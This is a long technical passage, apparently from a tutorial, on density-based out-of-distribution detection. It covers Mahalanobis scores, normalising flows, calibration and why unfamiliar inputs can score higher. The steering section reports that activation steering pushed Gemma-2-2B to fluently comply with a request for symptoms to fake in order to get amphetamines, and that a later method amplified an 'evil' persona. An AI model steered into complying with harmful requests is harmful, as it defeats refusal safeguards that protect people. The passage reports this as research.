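Even when the data are Gaussian, the estimated covariance can be very inaccurate. Suppose the moderators have 1,536 vectors in 768 dimensions, twice as many vectors as dimensions. Let the true mean be zero and the true covariance be the identity matrix, so that every direction has variance 1. To simplify the arithmetic, assume they know the mean and estimate only the covariance.

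The eigenvalues of a covariance matrix are the variances along its principal directions. Here all the true eigenvalues equal 1, but random matrix theory predicts that the eigenvalues of the sample covariance will spread between (1 − √(d/n))² and (1 + √(d/n))², or from about 0.09 to 2.9 when d/n = ½. By chance, the sample varies much more in some directions than in others, and the estimate includes these differences even though the source varies equally in every direction.

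The squared distances of the training points average exactly 768, because the covariance comes from those same points. A fresh point from the same source has an expected squared distance of

d × n / (n − d − 1) = 768 × 1,536 / 767 ≈ 1,538.

The two groups hardly overlap. Training points have a mean of 768 and a standard deviation of about 28, while fresh points have a mean of 1,538 and a standard deviation of about 111. If the moderators set the threshold at about 814, which 95 per cent of the training points pass, they will reject practically every new reply, however ordinary. They avoided this mistake earlier by setting their threshold using replies left out of the fitting.

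The estimated density is still too low at fresh points and too high at training points. At a typical fresh point, the estimated log density is about −1,357 nats, while the true value is about −1,090. At a typical training point, the estimate is about −972.

Held-out data can correct the threshold but not the ranking. Along a principal direction with sample variance λ, a new point adds 1/λ to the squared distance on average. This is 11.7 for the smallest eigenvalue and 0.34 for the largest, although the true variances are identical. The quarter of the directions with the smallest sample variances contributes about 60 per cent of the total. Random variation in those directions makes unfamiliar replies harder to distinguish, so a reply that would be three standard deviations above the average distance under the true covariance is only about 2.1 above it under the estimated covariance.

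Shrinkage helps in this example because averaging the sample covariance equally with the identity matrix narrows the range of eigenvalues to 0.54 to 1.96. But if the true variance is tiny in some directions, shrinkage inflates it and hides departures in those directions that should count.

More data also improve the Gaussian estimate, and much faster than they improve a kernel estimate. With 10,000 vectors, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a new point averages 832, and the log density is about 17 nats too low. The best kernel estimate on the same kind of data was about 200 nats too low. The improvement depends on the data being Gaussian.

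### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Low-variance directions cause problems in real networks too, even when the covariance is reasonably accurate. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the Mahalanobis score of a classifier for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, could distinguish those photographs from the ones in CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with ten other classes. The paper split the squared distance into one term per principal direction. In the 120 directions with the most variance, the CIFAR-10 photographs were clearly farther from the class means. In the remaining directions the two groups were about equally far away, but those directions made up a large part of the sum, and the full score had an AUROC of 0.75.

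Their remedy was to subtract a second distance. They fitted a background Gaussian to all the training data without regard to class and defined the relative Mahalanobis distance as

RMD_k(x) = M²_k(x) − M²_0(x),

where M²_k is the squared distance to class k and M²_0 the squared distance to the background. In a direction that does not separate the classes, the spread within a class is nearly the same as the spread overall, so the two terms almost cancel. The AUROC rose to 0.81. In a simulation where only one dimension distinguished unfamiliar points from familiar ones, it rose from 0.83 to 1.

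Multiplying the relative distance by −1/2 gives, apart from a constant, the logarithm of the density under class k divided by the density under the background. A later section explains why such ratios also stay the same under a change of coordinates. Linderman and colleagues prove that the relative score also closely tracks the log odds that an input belongs to a known cluster rather than a new one, provided the clusters are large, equal in size and alike in covariance, and their centres are far apart compared with their spread.

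The benefit of the relative score depends on how the encoder was trained. With the pre-trained language encoder BERT, it raised the AUROC for spotting requests outside a virtual assistant's scope from 0.75 to 0.92. After the researchers fine-tuned BERT on the assistant's own categories, the plain score reached 0.979 and the relative score 0.976. On a task with bacterial DNA, training the classifier from 50,000 to 500,000 steps raised its test accuracy from 82 to 86 per cent but lowered the plain score's AUROC from 0.66 to 0.53, which is little better than guessing.

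Researchers are still working on how to estimate the covariance well. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) also found the plain score weak on unfamiliar images that resemble familiar ones, and improved both scores by adjusting the covariance.

### Unequal lengths and other departures from Gaussian shape

If the vectors of a class followed a high-dimensional Gaussian, their lengths would be nearly equal, for the same reason that distances concentrate. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) found that the lengths are not nearly equal in many image networks. In SwinV2-B, an accurate ImageNet classifier, they varied widely within and between classes, with far more extreme values than the fitted Gaussians would produce.

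Vector length and Mahalanobis distance were strongly correlated, so images with short vectors received small distances whether or not they were familiar. Plain black or single-colour images often cause only weak activity in a network, which gives them short vectors, and the detector often accepted them as ordinary photographs.

Müller and Hein divide every vector by its length before estimating the means and the covariance, and do the same to the vector of each new input. They tested this on 44 publicly available ImageNet models and five sets of unfamiliar images, without retraining any model. They set thresholds that let 95 per cent of familiar images pass. The share of unfamiliar images that also passed fell from 42.5 to 34.9 per cent on average, and fell for 41 of the 44 models. For SwinV2-B on NINCO, a test set from which researchers had removed familiar objects, it fell from 58.2 to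 31.3 per cent. Two of the three exceptions already had vectors of fairly similar length.

After this step every vector lies on the surface of a sphere, so Kendrick's objection to densities over the full space applies. But the distribution of values along individual directions becomes closer to Gaussian, and the class variances become more similar, which is apparently enough to improve the ranking.

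Müller and Hein also fitted a more flexible density, a Gaussian mixture, to the normalised vectors and used its log density as the score, but it did worse. It let through 56.3 per cent of the unfamiliar images on average, compared with 52.7 per cent for a detector that uses only the classifier's highest class probability. They note that attempts to use such mixtures on ImageNet without changing the training have so far failed. A likely reason is that each class has few photographs.

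*MahaVar* (2026) builds on the normalised score and finds that the distances to all the classes are useful, not only the distance to the nearest class. A familiar image tends to lie close to one class and much farther from the rest.

Language model embeddings can also be irregular in that a few coordinates have far larger values than the others. A large but constant coordinate only shifts the mean, and the Mahalanobis distance corrects for a coordinate with a large variance. Normalising the embeddings to unit length is riskier. If one coordinate is typically 100 and the other 767 have a standard deviation of 1, that coordinate accounts for 93 per cent of the squared length. Dividing by the length then mostly means dividing by that coordinate, so its fluctuations rescale all the others. The gains from normalisation on image models may therefore not carry over to such embeddings.

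### Changing the encoder

Another response is to train the encoder so that a simple Gaussian works. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) wanted to prevent feature collapse, in which a network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same region as familiar ones. They used a network with shortcut connections between layers and limited how strongly each layer could stretch its input. Together these encourage the network to keep distances between embeddings roughly proportional to distances between inputs. They then fitted one Gaussian per class, each with its own covariance, which didn't require EM because the labels were known.

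The density, trained on CIFAR-10, detected photographs of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.979, compared with 0.944 for the uncertainty in the classifier's own output. An ensemble of five networks, which takes about five times as much computation to run, scored 0.977. The method was influential, and *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty estimation, still describes it. However, the method's successes were mostly on small images.

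Mukhoti and colleagues also tested the density on handwritten digits, some of them deliberately ambiguous. Clear and ambiguous digits had overlapping densities, so density did not show which digits the classifier was likely to get wrong. They used the classifier's output probabilities to identify those. Bishop had separated the same two sources of error in the 1990s.

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) shows more clearly how much an encoder's training matters. It compares detectors across combinations of two main network designs, three training methods and four image datasets, with the unfamiliar datasets sorted into near, middle and far groups. For each setting, it uses rank tests to find the group of detectors that are statistically indistinguishable from the best.

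No detector performed best in every setting. On convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between the classifier's outputs worked best for unfamiliar images that resembled the training data, and scores based on the geometry of the embeddings became more competitive as the images grew more different. On fine-tuned vision transformers, the best-performing scores were mostly those that measure how much of a vector a low-dimensional model of the training data fails to reproduce.

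The rankings varied with measurable properties of the embeddings, especially how tightly each class had contracted around its mean. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier could use these properties alone to predict a shortlist of good detectors for a network design they had left out of the fitting. Choosing from the shortlist narrowed the performance gap to the best available detector by 55 to 80 per cent, compared with always using the single strongest detector. They attribute the Mahalanobis score's uneven performance to the geometry of the raw embeddings rather than to a faulty principle, and cite the gains from normalisation as evidence.

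Tighter classes do not always make unfamiliar inputs easier to detect. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) added a training penalty that pulled each class towards its centre. Classification accuracy improved, but the average AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images fell from 0.948 to 0.937. The difference is small. Ray also trained part of the detector on images from one of the unfamiliar test sources, so the scores are probably too high.

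### Language-model embeddings

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) applied both Mahalanobis scores to text. They fine-tuned a model to summarise BBC news articles and gave it documents from other sources. For each document, they averaged the model's final-layer vectors to get one embedding of the input and another of the generated summary. They fitted Gaussians to embeddings from 10,000 BBC examples and background Gaussians to embeddings from 10,000 general web pages.

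They compared the scores with perplexity, which is high when a model gives low probability to the words it produces. They also trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to tell BBC embeddings from background ones. These are the AUROCs for scores computed from the summaries:

| Score | CNN and Daily Mail articles | Reddit stories | Forum threads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.424 | 0.909 | 0.800 |
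| Mahalanobis | 0.944 | 0.985 | 0.973 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.958 | 0.998 | 0.993 |
| Logistic regression | 0.989 | 1.000 | 0.998 |

Perplexity did worse than guessing on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, because the model tended to give its summaries of these unfamiliar articles higher probability than its summaries of BBC articles. Summaries with high probability could still be bad, and a common failure was to summarise a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted".

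Logistic regression separated the sources at least as well as the Gaussians did, even though it estimates only a boundary between two sets of embeddings and not a density. High AUROCs are therefore not evidence that a fitted Gaussian has the right density. Its log density can be wrong by hundreds of nats at every point and still separate two datasets almost perfectly, as long as the embeddings differ in a direction that the score weights heavily enough. The Gaussian scores had one advantage over the regression. The relative distance placed other news articles between BBC articles and casual dialogue, whereas the regression scores for news and dialogue largely overlapped.

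The method failed on one set of texts, legal documents given to an English-to-French translation model. The relative score computed from the input had an AUROC of 0.389, meaning that the legal documents tended to score as more familiar than the model's own test data. Nearly half the distinct words in these documents also occurred in the training data. The model translated the documents well, so a filter that let them through would have done no harm.

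Ren and colleagues also asked crowd workers to rate summaries from 1 to 5. Across BBC and unfamiliar sources together, the relative score for summaries had a rank correlation of 0.385 with the ratings, compared with 0.300 for perplexity. Among BBC articles alone, its correlation was only 0.053, compared with 0.256 for perplexity. The score could detect differences in summary quality between sources, but it was almost no use for choosing between summaries of BBC articles. The cooking forum's moderators also have to choose within a single source, since all their replies come from one forum.

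### Reducing the dimension before steering a model

Gaussian scores can also be used to limit how far someone edits a model's internal activations. In activation steering, a researcher adds a vector v, scaled by a strength α, to the activations to make a behaviour more likely. If α is too small, nothing changes, and if it is too large, the text becomes incoherent. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) chooses α separately for each layer and each token. The method fits a Gaussian to activations from prompts on which the model shows the desired behaviour, and finds the distance within which 95 per cent of those activations lie. It then uses the largest α that keeps the edited activation within that distance. Because the squared distance is a quadratic function of α, this value can be calculated directly with a formula. If no α brings the activation within the distance,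 the method uses the one that brings it closest.

Before fitting the Gaussian, Vogels and colleagues reduce the dimension with principal component analysis, which keeps only the directions of greatest variance. This removes most of the covariance error. If the earlier worked example used 20 directions instead of 768, the average squared distance would be 20 for training points and 20.3 for fresh points. In tests on the language model Gemma-2-2B, steering worked best when the retained directions held between 30 and 42 per cent of the variance. They attribute the decline above that range to the difficulty of judging distances in many dimensions.

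This step could discard the direction that matters, as with the cooking temperature of chicken. They argue that this won't happen when the difference between prompts with and without the behaviour is larger than the variation within each group. A broad behaviour, such as refusing a request, may meet this condition.

Across six models and three open-ended tasks, the method had the best average rank for changing behaviour among the four methods compared, although two simpler methods with a fixed steering strength produced text with lower perplexity. The clearest gain was over MERA, which sets the strength from the output of a linear classifier. In a refusal test on Llama-3.1-8B, the method's text had a perplexity of 5.4, compared with 27.5 for MERA's.

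In one of their examples, Gemma-2-2B was asked which symptoms to describe to a doctor in order to get high on prescription amphetamines. With MERA, the model produced broken fragments, and with In-Distribution Steering, it gave a fluent list of symptoms. The distance limit kept the activations close to those that accompany the chosen behaviour, which here was complying with a harmful request.

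## How normalising flows compute a density and where the value goes wrong

A normalising flow fits oddly shaped data by bending the space until the data look like draws from a single standard Gaussian, whereas a Gaussian mixture adds more Gaussians. The density of an input under the flow depends on where the flow sends it and how much the flow stretches the space around it.

### The change-of-variables formula

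In one dimension, take a smooth increasing function f that turns a data value x into a standard Gaussian value z = f(x). It turns a tiny interval of width dx around x into an interval of width f′(x) dx around z. Both intervals hold the same probability, because f moves the data without adding or removing any. If N is the standard Gaussian density, then

p(x) dx = N(f(x)) f′(x) dx, and so p(x) = N(f(x)) f′(x).

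For example, f(x) = (x − 0.2) / 0.05 has a slope of 20 everywhere. At x = 0.2 the density is 0.399 × 20 = 7.98, which matches the earlier peak height for a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.05. The slope of a curved function varies with x. If f(x) = log x, the slope at x = 2 is ½, so the density there is N(0.693) × ½, or 0.157.

With many coordinates, volume replaces width. The Jacobian J_f(x) is the matrix of all partial derivatives ∂f_i/∂x_j, and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f multiplies a small volume around x. In logarithms,

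log p(x) = log N(f(x)) + log |det J_f(x)|.

The last term, the log-determinant, is positive where f expands the space. There, f maps a small volume of the data space to a larger volume of the Gaussian's space, so the density at a data point must be higher than the Gaussian density at the point it maps to.

Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) explain in *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* that a flow can chain many simple invertible functions, because the chain is also invertible and its log-determinant is the sum of theirs. But computing the determinant of a general 768 × 768 matrix takes on the order of 768³, or 450 million, operations for every input and every layer. Designers therefore choose functions whose determinants are easy to compute.

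### A coupling layer with numbers

An affine coupling layer leaves half of the coordinates unchanged and uses them to compute a scale and shift for the other half. An example input is the vector x = (0.5, −1.0, 2.0, 0.3).

1. Split it into (0.5, −1.0) and (2.0, 0.3).
2. Feed (0.5, −1.0) to a small neural network. Suppose it returns the scales 0.5 and 3 and the shifts −0.6 and 0.1.
3. Scale and shift the other half: 2.0 × 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.4, and 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 = 1.0. The output is z = (0.5, −1.0, 0.4, 1.0).
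4. To invert the layer, feed (0.5, −1.0) to the network again, get the same scales and shifts, and undo them: (0.4 + 0.6) / 0.5 = 2.0, and (1.0 − 0.1) / 3 = 0.3.
5. Add the logarithms of the scales to get the log-determinant: log 0.5 + log 3 = 0.405.

The last step is simple because the Jacobian is triangular. The unchanged coordinates do not depend on the others, so all the entries on one side of the diagonal are zero and the determinant is the product of the diagonal entries, 1 × 1 × 0.5 × 3. The small network can be arbitrarily complicated because inverting the layer does not require inverting the network.

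If this layer were the whole flow, the Gaussian term would be −4.881 nats and the log density would be −4.881 + 0.405 = −4.476 nats. Real flows stack many such layers and rearrange the coordinates between them so that every coordinate gets changed.

An autoregressive flow applies the same idea one coordinate at a time. The scale and shift for coordinate i depend on coordinates 1 to i − 1, so the Jacobian is also triangular. Papamakarios and colleagues use this structure to prove that some flow can represent any density that is positive everywhere and has smooth enough conditional distributions. The proof does not guarantee that training will find that flow.

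A continuous flow replaces the layers with a velocity v(z, t) that carries each point from the Gaussian at time 0 to the data at time 1. The log density then changes gradually along the path:

log p(x) = log N(z(0)) − ∫ tr(∂v/∂z) dt, taken from t = 0 to t = 1.

The trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries and measures how fast the space is expanding. Flow matching, a popular training method, draws a straight line from a random Gaussian vector to a data vector and trains the network to predict the velocity along that line.

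Coupling and autoregressive flows are usually trained by maximum likelihood, which adjusts the network to raise the average log density of the training data. For a single coordinate with f(x) = sx and data with mean 0 and variance σ², this average is −½s²σ² + log s plus a constant. The first term, from the Gaussian, falls as the outputs get larger, while the second, the log-determinant, rises as the flow stretches the data more. Their sum is highest at s = 1/σ, where the output has variance 1.

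Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* that this objective acts only on the training data. The total probability must still equal 1, but the network's design largely determines how probability is distributed away from those data.

### Calibration

A density model is calibrated if a region to which it assigns 90 per cent of the probability contains 90 per cent of new data, and likewise for other percentages. Many regions contain 90 per cent of the probability, so testers usually use the smallest, called the highest-density region, which consists of all points where the model's density exceeds some threshold.

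To test a flow fitted to the cooking forum's replies, the moderators could draw 10,000 vectors from the flow and find the log density that 90 per cent of them exceed. They would then score replies left out of the fitting. If only 70 per cent of those replies exceed the same value, the flow is overconfident, meaning it concentrates its probability in too small a region. If 97 per cent do, it is underconfident. The moderators can't detect either problem with their existing threshold of 1,180 nats, because they set it using real replies, not samples from the flow.

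The probability integral transform checks calibration at all percentages at once. In one dimension, it replaces each new value with the probability the model assigns to smaller values. If the model is calibrated, the results are uniform between 0 and 1. Dheur and Ben Taieb (2025) note in *Multivariate Latent Recalibration for Conditional Normalizing Flows* that this uniformity no longer holds for a joint distribution of several variables. Testers therefore reduce each vector to one number, such as its density, and apply the transform to that number.

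Even a model of the right shape can fail badly. In the earlier example, the data were Gaussian and so was the model, with a covariance estimated from 10,000 vectors in 768 dimensions. The model's 90 per cent region contains all points with a squared Mahalanobis distance below about 819, but fresh points average 832, so the region holds only about 39 per cent of them.

Some of the best evidence on flows comes from simulation-based inference, in which scientists use a simulator to work out which parameter values could have produced an observation. A flow can represent the posterior, the distribution of plausible parameters given the observation. Because researchers know the simulator's inputs, they can count how often the true parameters fall inside the flow's 90 per cent region.

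In *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) tested simulation-based inference methods on seven problems, ranging from a toy example to gravitational waves. All the methods, including those based on flows, could produce overconfident posteriors. Averaging several separately trained models gave higher coverage on average.

They also explain why a general measure of accuracy can miss this. In their example, one approximation of the posterior is too narrow and another is too wide, but a classifier distinguishes samples of each from samples of the true posterior equally well, with an AUROC of 0.7. Only the narrow one would lead a scientist to rule out plausible parameter values. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026), which includes a chapter based on this work, also treats underconfidence as much less harmful than overconfidence. A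 forum has less reason to prefer underconfidence, because if the moderators took their threshold from the model, overconfidence would lead them to reject ordinary replies and underconfidence would lead them to accept strange ones.

Dheur and Ben Taieb test calibration in the flow's Gaussian space. A correct flow maps held-out data to standard Gaussian vectors, whose lengths follow a known distribution. In 768 dimensions, the lengths should average 27.7 with a standard deviation of 0.7. If held-out replies had lengths around 30, the flow would be overconfident, and the Gaussian term of the log-density would be about 66 nats lower for real replies than for the flow's own samples.

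Their remedy rescales the vectors so that the lengths have the right distribution. It consistently improved calibration and log-likelihood on 29 tabular datasets and one image dataset. However, a test of lengths would miss vectors that have the right length but cluster in a few directions.

*Short-Term Turbulence Prediction for Seeing Using Machine Learning* (2026) forecasts the atmospheric blur in telescope images and corrects the coverage of its forecasts with a temperature, a number that widens or narrows the predicted distribution. The usual way to apply a temperature is to raise the density to a power and rescale it. For a single density, this changes the size of the 90 per cent region but not the ranking of inputs.

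Good calibration does not make a model informative either. Hermans and colleagues give the example of a posterior that is identical to the scientist's prior beliefs whatever the observation, which has perfect coverage on average. The test also uses fresh data from the same source, so a flow can pass it and still give high density to some kinds of unfamiliar input.

### Bridges between clusters

One cause of error is that a flow is continuous in both directions, so it can stretch and bend the Gaussian but can't split it into separate pieces. If replies about baking and canning form two clusters with nothing in between, the flow still has to assign some probability to a region connecting them.

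A one-dimensional example shows how much probability a flow assigns to the bridge between clusters. Half the data lies around −3 and half around 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. The function that turns Gaussian values into data must cross between the clusters near the middle of the Gaussian. If its slope never exceeds M, it maps a range of Gaussian values at least 3/M wide into the gap between −1.5 and 1.5.

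| Steepest slope M | Probability in the gap | Log density at 0, relative to a cluster's peak |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12% | −2.8 nats |
| 100 | 1.2% | −5.1 nats |
| 1,000 | 0.12% | −7.4 nats |
| True distribution | 0.00003% | −49.3 nats |

Each tenfold increase in slope removes 90 per cent of the misplaced probability but lowers the log density in the gap by only 2.3 nats. The small drop matters more in high dimensions. If the other 767 coordinates are independent Gaussians, ordinary variation in them moves the log density by about 20 nats in either direction. Under the true density, a point in the gap would usually still stand out, because it is 49 nats below the peak. The flow's penalty of 5 or 7 nats would be too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation.

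Cornish, Caterini and colleagues (2019) prove a general version of this result in *Relaxing Bijectivity Constraints with Continuously Indexed Normalising Flows*. A distribution's support is the region where it puts its probability. If the supports of the starting distribution and the data have different numbers of pieces or holes, a flow can approach the data distribution only if its bi-Lipschitz constant grows without limit. This constant is the largest factor by which the flow or its inverse stretches any distance. A similar result applies when the gap between pieces contains a little data, as real gaps probably do.

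They illustrate the problem with residual flows, which limit how much each layer can stretch its input. On two-dimensional datasets, a 10-layer residual flow visibly leaked probability outside the data. A 100-layer one leaked less but still had a lower average log density than their 10-layer alternative. The alternative replaces the single invertible function with a continuous family of them and chooses among them at random, so that probability can take different routes. However, it allows only a lower bound on the density to be computed, not the exact value.

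Another option is to start from several Gaussians instead of one. *Variations and Relaxations of Normalizing Flows* (2023) attributes the smearing between clusters to starting from a single-peaked Gaussian. With several Gaussians, the designer has to choose how many to use, as with a mixture model.

### Thin surfaces and unbounded likelihood

The opposite problem arises when the data occupy too little of the space. Suppose the forum's embeddings vary with standard deviation 1 in 68 directions and only 0.01 in the remaining 700. A flow that learns the narrow width can expand each of those 700 directions by a factor of 100, which adds log 100 = 4.605 nats per direction to the log density of a typical reply, or about 3,224 nats in total.

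By comparison, underestimating the share of canning replies by a factor of 10 lowers the log density of each canning reply by only 2.3 nats. A moderator would want the density to show how common different replies are, but the training objective depends far more on finding the exact width of directions in which replies barely differ. An error in that width can also change how replies rank by density. If the true width is 0.01 everywhere but the flow models it as 0.008 around one topic, typical replies on that topic score about 41 nats too low.

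When the data lie exactly on a surface, the width is zero and the likelihood has no upper limit. Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2022) call the result manifold overfitting in *Diagnosing and Fixing Manifold Overfitting in Deep Generative Models*. In their simplest example, 30 per cent of the data equal −1 and 70 per cent equal 1, and the model is a mixture of two narrow Gaussians at those points. A model with the wrong weights, 80 and 20 per cent, scores 0.58 nats per data point lower than a model of the same width with the right weights. Halving the width of both Gaussians raises its score by 0.69 nats per data point, which more than makes up the difference. Repeated halving can raise the wrong model's likelihood without limit.

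Their theorem extends this to smooth surfaces. For any smooth distribution on the surface, whether or not it matches the data, some sequence of densities approaches that distribution while growing to infinity at every point on the surface. A high likelihood is therefore evidence that the model has learned where the surface is, but not that it has learned how the data are distributed over it.

They also observed the problem in trained models. They trained a variational autoencoder, which compresses data into a code and reconstructs the data from it, on the two-point data. After they rounded its outputs to the nearer point, the value 1 had a probability of 0.53 instead of 0.7. For data on a circle, another type of model correctly concentrated its density around the circle but put the peak at the top instead of on the right.

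Collecting more data does not fix manifold overfitting, and checking the likelihood on held-out data does not detect it. In ordinary overfitting, the model assigns high density to the training points and low density to fresh ones. In manifold overfitting, fresh points lie on the same surface as the training points, so the model assigns them equally high density.

Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues recommend compressing the data to a few dimensions before fitting the density. They measured the quality of generated images by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they match better. An autoencoder alone scored 197 on handwritten digits and 312 on photographs of house numbers. Adding a flow after the autoencoder lowered the scores to 70 and 53. A larger autoencoder trained on data with added noise, which gives the surface some thickness,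 improved only to 186 on the digits and 302 on the house numbers. Compressing the data risks losing a direction that matters.

Embeddings may not lie on a smooth surface, as the section on kernel estimates explained. But the 3,224 nats in the forum example depend only on large differences in width between directions, not on an exact surface.

### When the inverse fails numerically

Separated clusters and thin surfaces both require a flow to stretch some distances by large factors, which can make its inverse fail on a computer. One example from Behrmann and colleagues is a layer that multiplies a coordinate by 0.1 and adds 0.123456789. Each such layer shrinks the difference between two inputs tenfold. Single-precision numbers hold about seven significant digits, so after eight layers, inputs that differed by nearly 1 can become identical. The inverse exists mathematically, but it multiplies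 any rounding error by 10 at every layer.

Behrmann and colleagues tested this on Glow, a coupling flow, trained on small photographs from CIFAR-10. They ran images through the flow and back, then compared the results with the originals. The reconstruction error was infinite for every image of random noise, 37 per cent of texture images and 25 per cent of photographs of places. The change-of-variables formula no longer applies to such images, so their log density has no clear meaning. A residual flow reconstructed all the images. This fits the trade-off that Cornish and colleagues describe, in which limiting the stretch makes the inverse reliable but restricts the densities a flow can represent.

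A flow trained on photographs of celebrities also failed closer to its training data. Some of its own samples contained undefined pixel values. By searching within the tiny rounding range around a training image, Behrmann and colleagues could also find inputs that the flow reconstructed badly. These problems were not immediately visible in the training loss.

Restricting the scales to between 0.5 and 1, instead of 0 and 1, removed the visible failures in the CIFAR-10 experiment without worsening the likelihood on test images, but it does not guarantee stability everywhere. An engineer can also reconstruct each input and disregard its density if the reconstruction error is large.

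That check would not catch every problem. Glow reconstructed photographs of house numbers almost perfectly, yet those photographs are the standard example of unfamiliar images that receive higher likelihood than the training data, for reasons the next section explains.

### Flows on embeddings

In 2020, Bohan Li and colleagues introduced BERT-flow, an early use of flows on sentence embeddings. They kept the language encoder BERT fixed and trained a flow to map its sentence vectors to a standard Gaussian distribution. The original vectors crowd into a narrow part of the space, which makes unrelated sentences look similar. Similarities between the transformed vectors agreed better with human ratings of similarity in meaning. Li and colleagues used the flow to improve these comparisons, not to accept or reject sentences by their density.

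Later work by Thapa Chhetri, Kumar and colleagues, *Latent Sculpting for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025), does use the density to detect cyberattacks in network traffic. They first train an encoder to pull normal connections into a compact cluster and push known attacks away from it. An autoregressive flow then estimates the density of the 64-dimensional embeddings of normal traffic. The AUROC averaged 0.913 on kinds of attack that were absent from training.

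The flow clearly helped, because distance from the cluster's centre alone missed nearly all the infiltration attacks, which are a stealthy type. But the result depended on the random starting point of training. In three runs, the full system caught 97, 44 and 94 per cent of these attacks. The test was also small, since these percentages match 35, 16 and 34 out of 36 cases. The threshold also flagged about 18 per cent of normal connections.

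*Distributional Uncertainty for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Kim, Jo and colleagues, 2025) applies a flow to the features of a network that labels every pixel of a street scene, to find objects that do not belong on the road. The AUROC was 0.973 on one test set but only 0.707 on RoadAnomaly, where the entropy of the network's class probabilities already reached 0.695 and GMMSeg, a competitor based on Gaussian mixtures, scored 0.847. Kim and colleagues also trained their system on examples of out-of-place objects, so the 0.973 cannot be attributed to density alone.

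Two studies of other kinds of data show how hard the values are to interpret. *FlowGuard* (Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) trained a continuous flow on CIFAR-10 photographs to detect artificial images that an attacker sends to a classifier to copy it. In one example, five ordinary photographs from the same familiar source had log densities between 8,479 and 16,886 nats, a difference of more than 8,000, while five artificial images scored around −1,400. The AUROC was 0.92 for one type of attack and 1.00 for another, but the chosen threshold also rejected 17 per cent of ordinary photographs.

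In *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization*, Tumay, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared five density estimators on records that pair the condition of a simulated robot or a heart patient with the action taken. They created unfamiliar records by adding noise with a shifted mean. A coupling flow separated familiar from unfamiliar records best on two of three robot tasks, another kind of model did best on the third, and a continuous flow did best on the medical data. The log densities differed so much in scale between types of model that the team had to compress the penalties derived from them into a fixed range.

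Their thresholds were also poor, even when they ranked the records well. On the robot tasks, the kernel estimate had a high AUROC but an accuracy close to chance. The continuous flow's threshold accepted only about half the familiar records.

### A generative model of activations

A model that learns the distribution of embeddings can be useful even if no one uses it to compute a density. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) used flow matching to train a network on one billion internal activation vectors from a language model. Like In-Distribution Steering in the previous section, their method tries to keep edited activations realistic, but it doesn't assume a Gaussian distribution or compute a distance limit.

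After adding a steering vector to an activation, the method mixes the result with an equal part of random noise and uses the trained network to remove the noise in 20 steps. The noise hides the unusual details from the edit, and the network replaces them with details typical of real activations. Enough of the edited vector survives to preserve its meaning. In tests on a model with eight billion parameters, this produced more fluent text at the same steering strength. At equal fluency, it also made an undesirable trait, an "evil" persona, more pronounced.

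Luo and colleagues checked that the network had learned the distribution by comparing 50,000 generated activations with real ones, using a distance between their means and covariances. For a smaller language model, the distance was 0.53, against 0.22 between two sets of real activations. For reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder, a common tool for breaking activations into interpretable parts, it was 1.99. The distance is computed over whole sets of activations, so it does not test whether the density at any single point is right.

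The steering method needs only a direction in which to move an activation at each step, so it doesn't need that density, set a threshold or compare log densities between inputs. The formula for continuous flows could in principle turn the trained network into a density estimator, but Luo and colleagues don't use it that way. They suggest, as future work, that a high training loss on an activation might mark it as unusual.

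## Why simple or unfamiliar inputs can receive higher density

Screening inputs by density works only if unfamiliar inputs, including very simple ones, score below familiar ones. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that this fails for several kinds of generative model. They trained Glow, the coupling flow from the previous section, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then used it to score photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. On average, Glow gave the house numbers higher likelihoods than the CIFAR-10 photographs, including those it was trained on.

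The results are in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density divided by the number of coordinates. A lower figure means a higher density. The figure is roughly the number of bits per pixel value that a compression program based on the model would need, compared with 8 for an uncompressed image.

| Flow trained on | New images from the same dataset | Images from another dataset | A single constant shade | Random pixels |
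|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN house numbers) | 0.589 | 15.773 |
| FashionMNIST clothing | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST digits) | 0.339 | 8.686 |

The gap between 3.464 and 2.389 is per pixel value, and each image has 3,072 pixel values. The average image of a house number therefore has a log density about 2,290 nats higher than the average new CIFAR-10 photograph, and a blank image has a higher density than either.

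The same thing happened when a flow trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, scored house numbers, and when a flow trained on ImageNet scored house numbers or CIFAR photographs. It also happened with a PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time, and with a variational autoencoder. Averaging the likelihoods of five flows made almost no difference. Stopping training early would not have helped, because the house numbers scored higher throughout.

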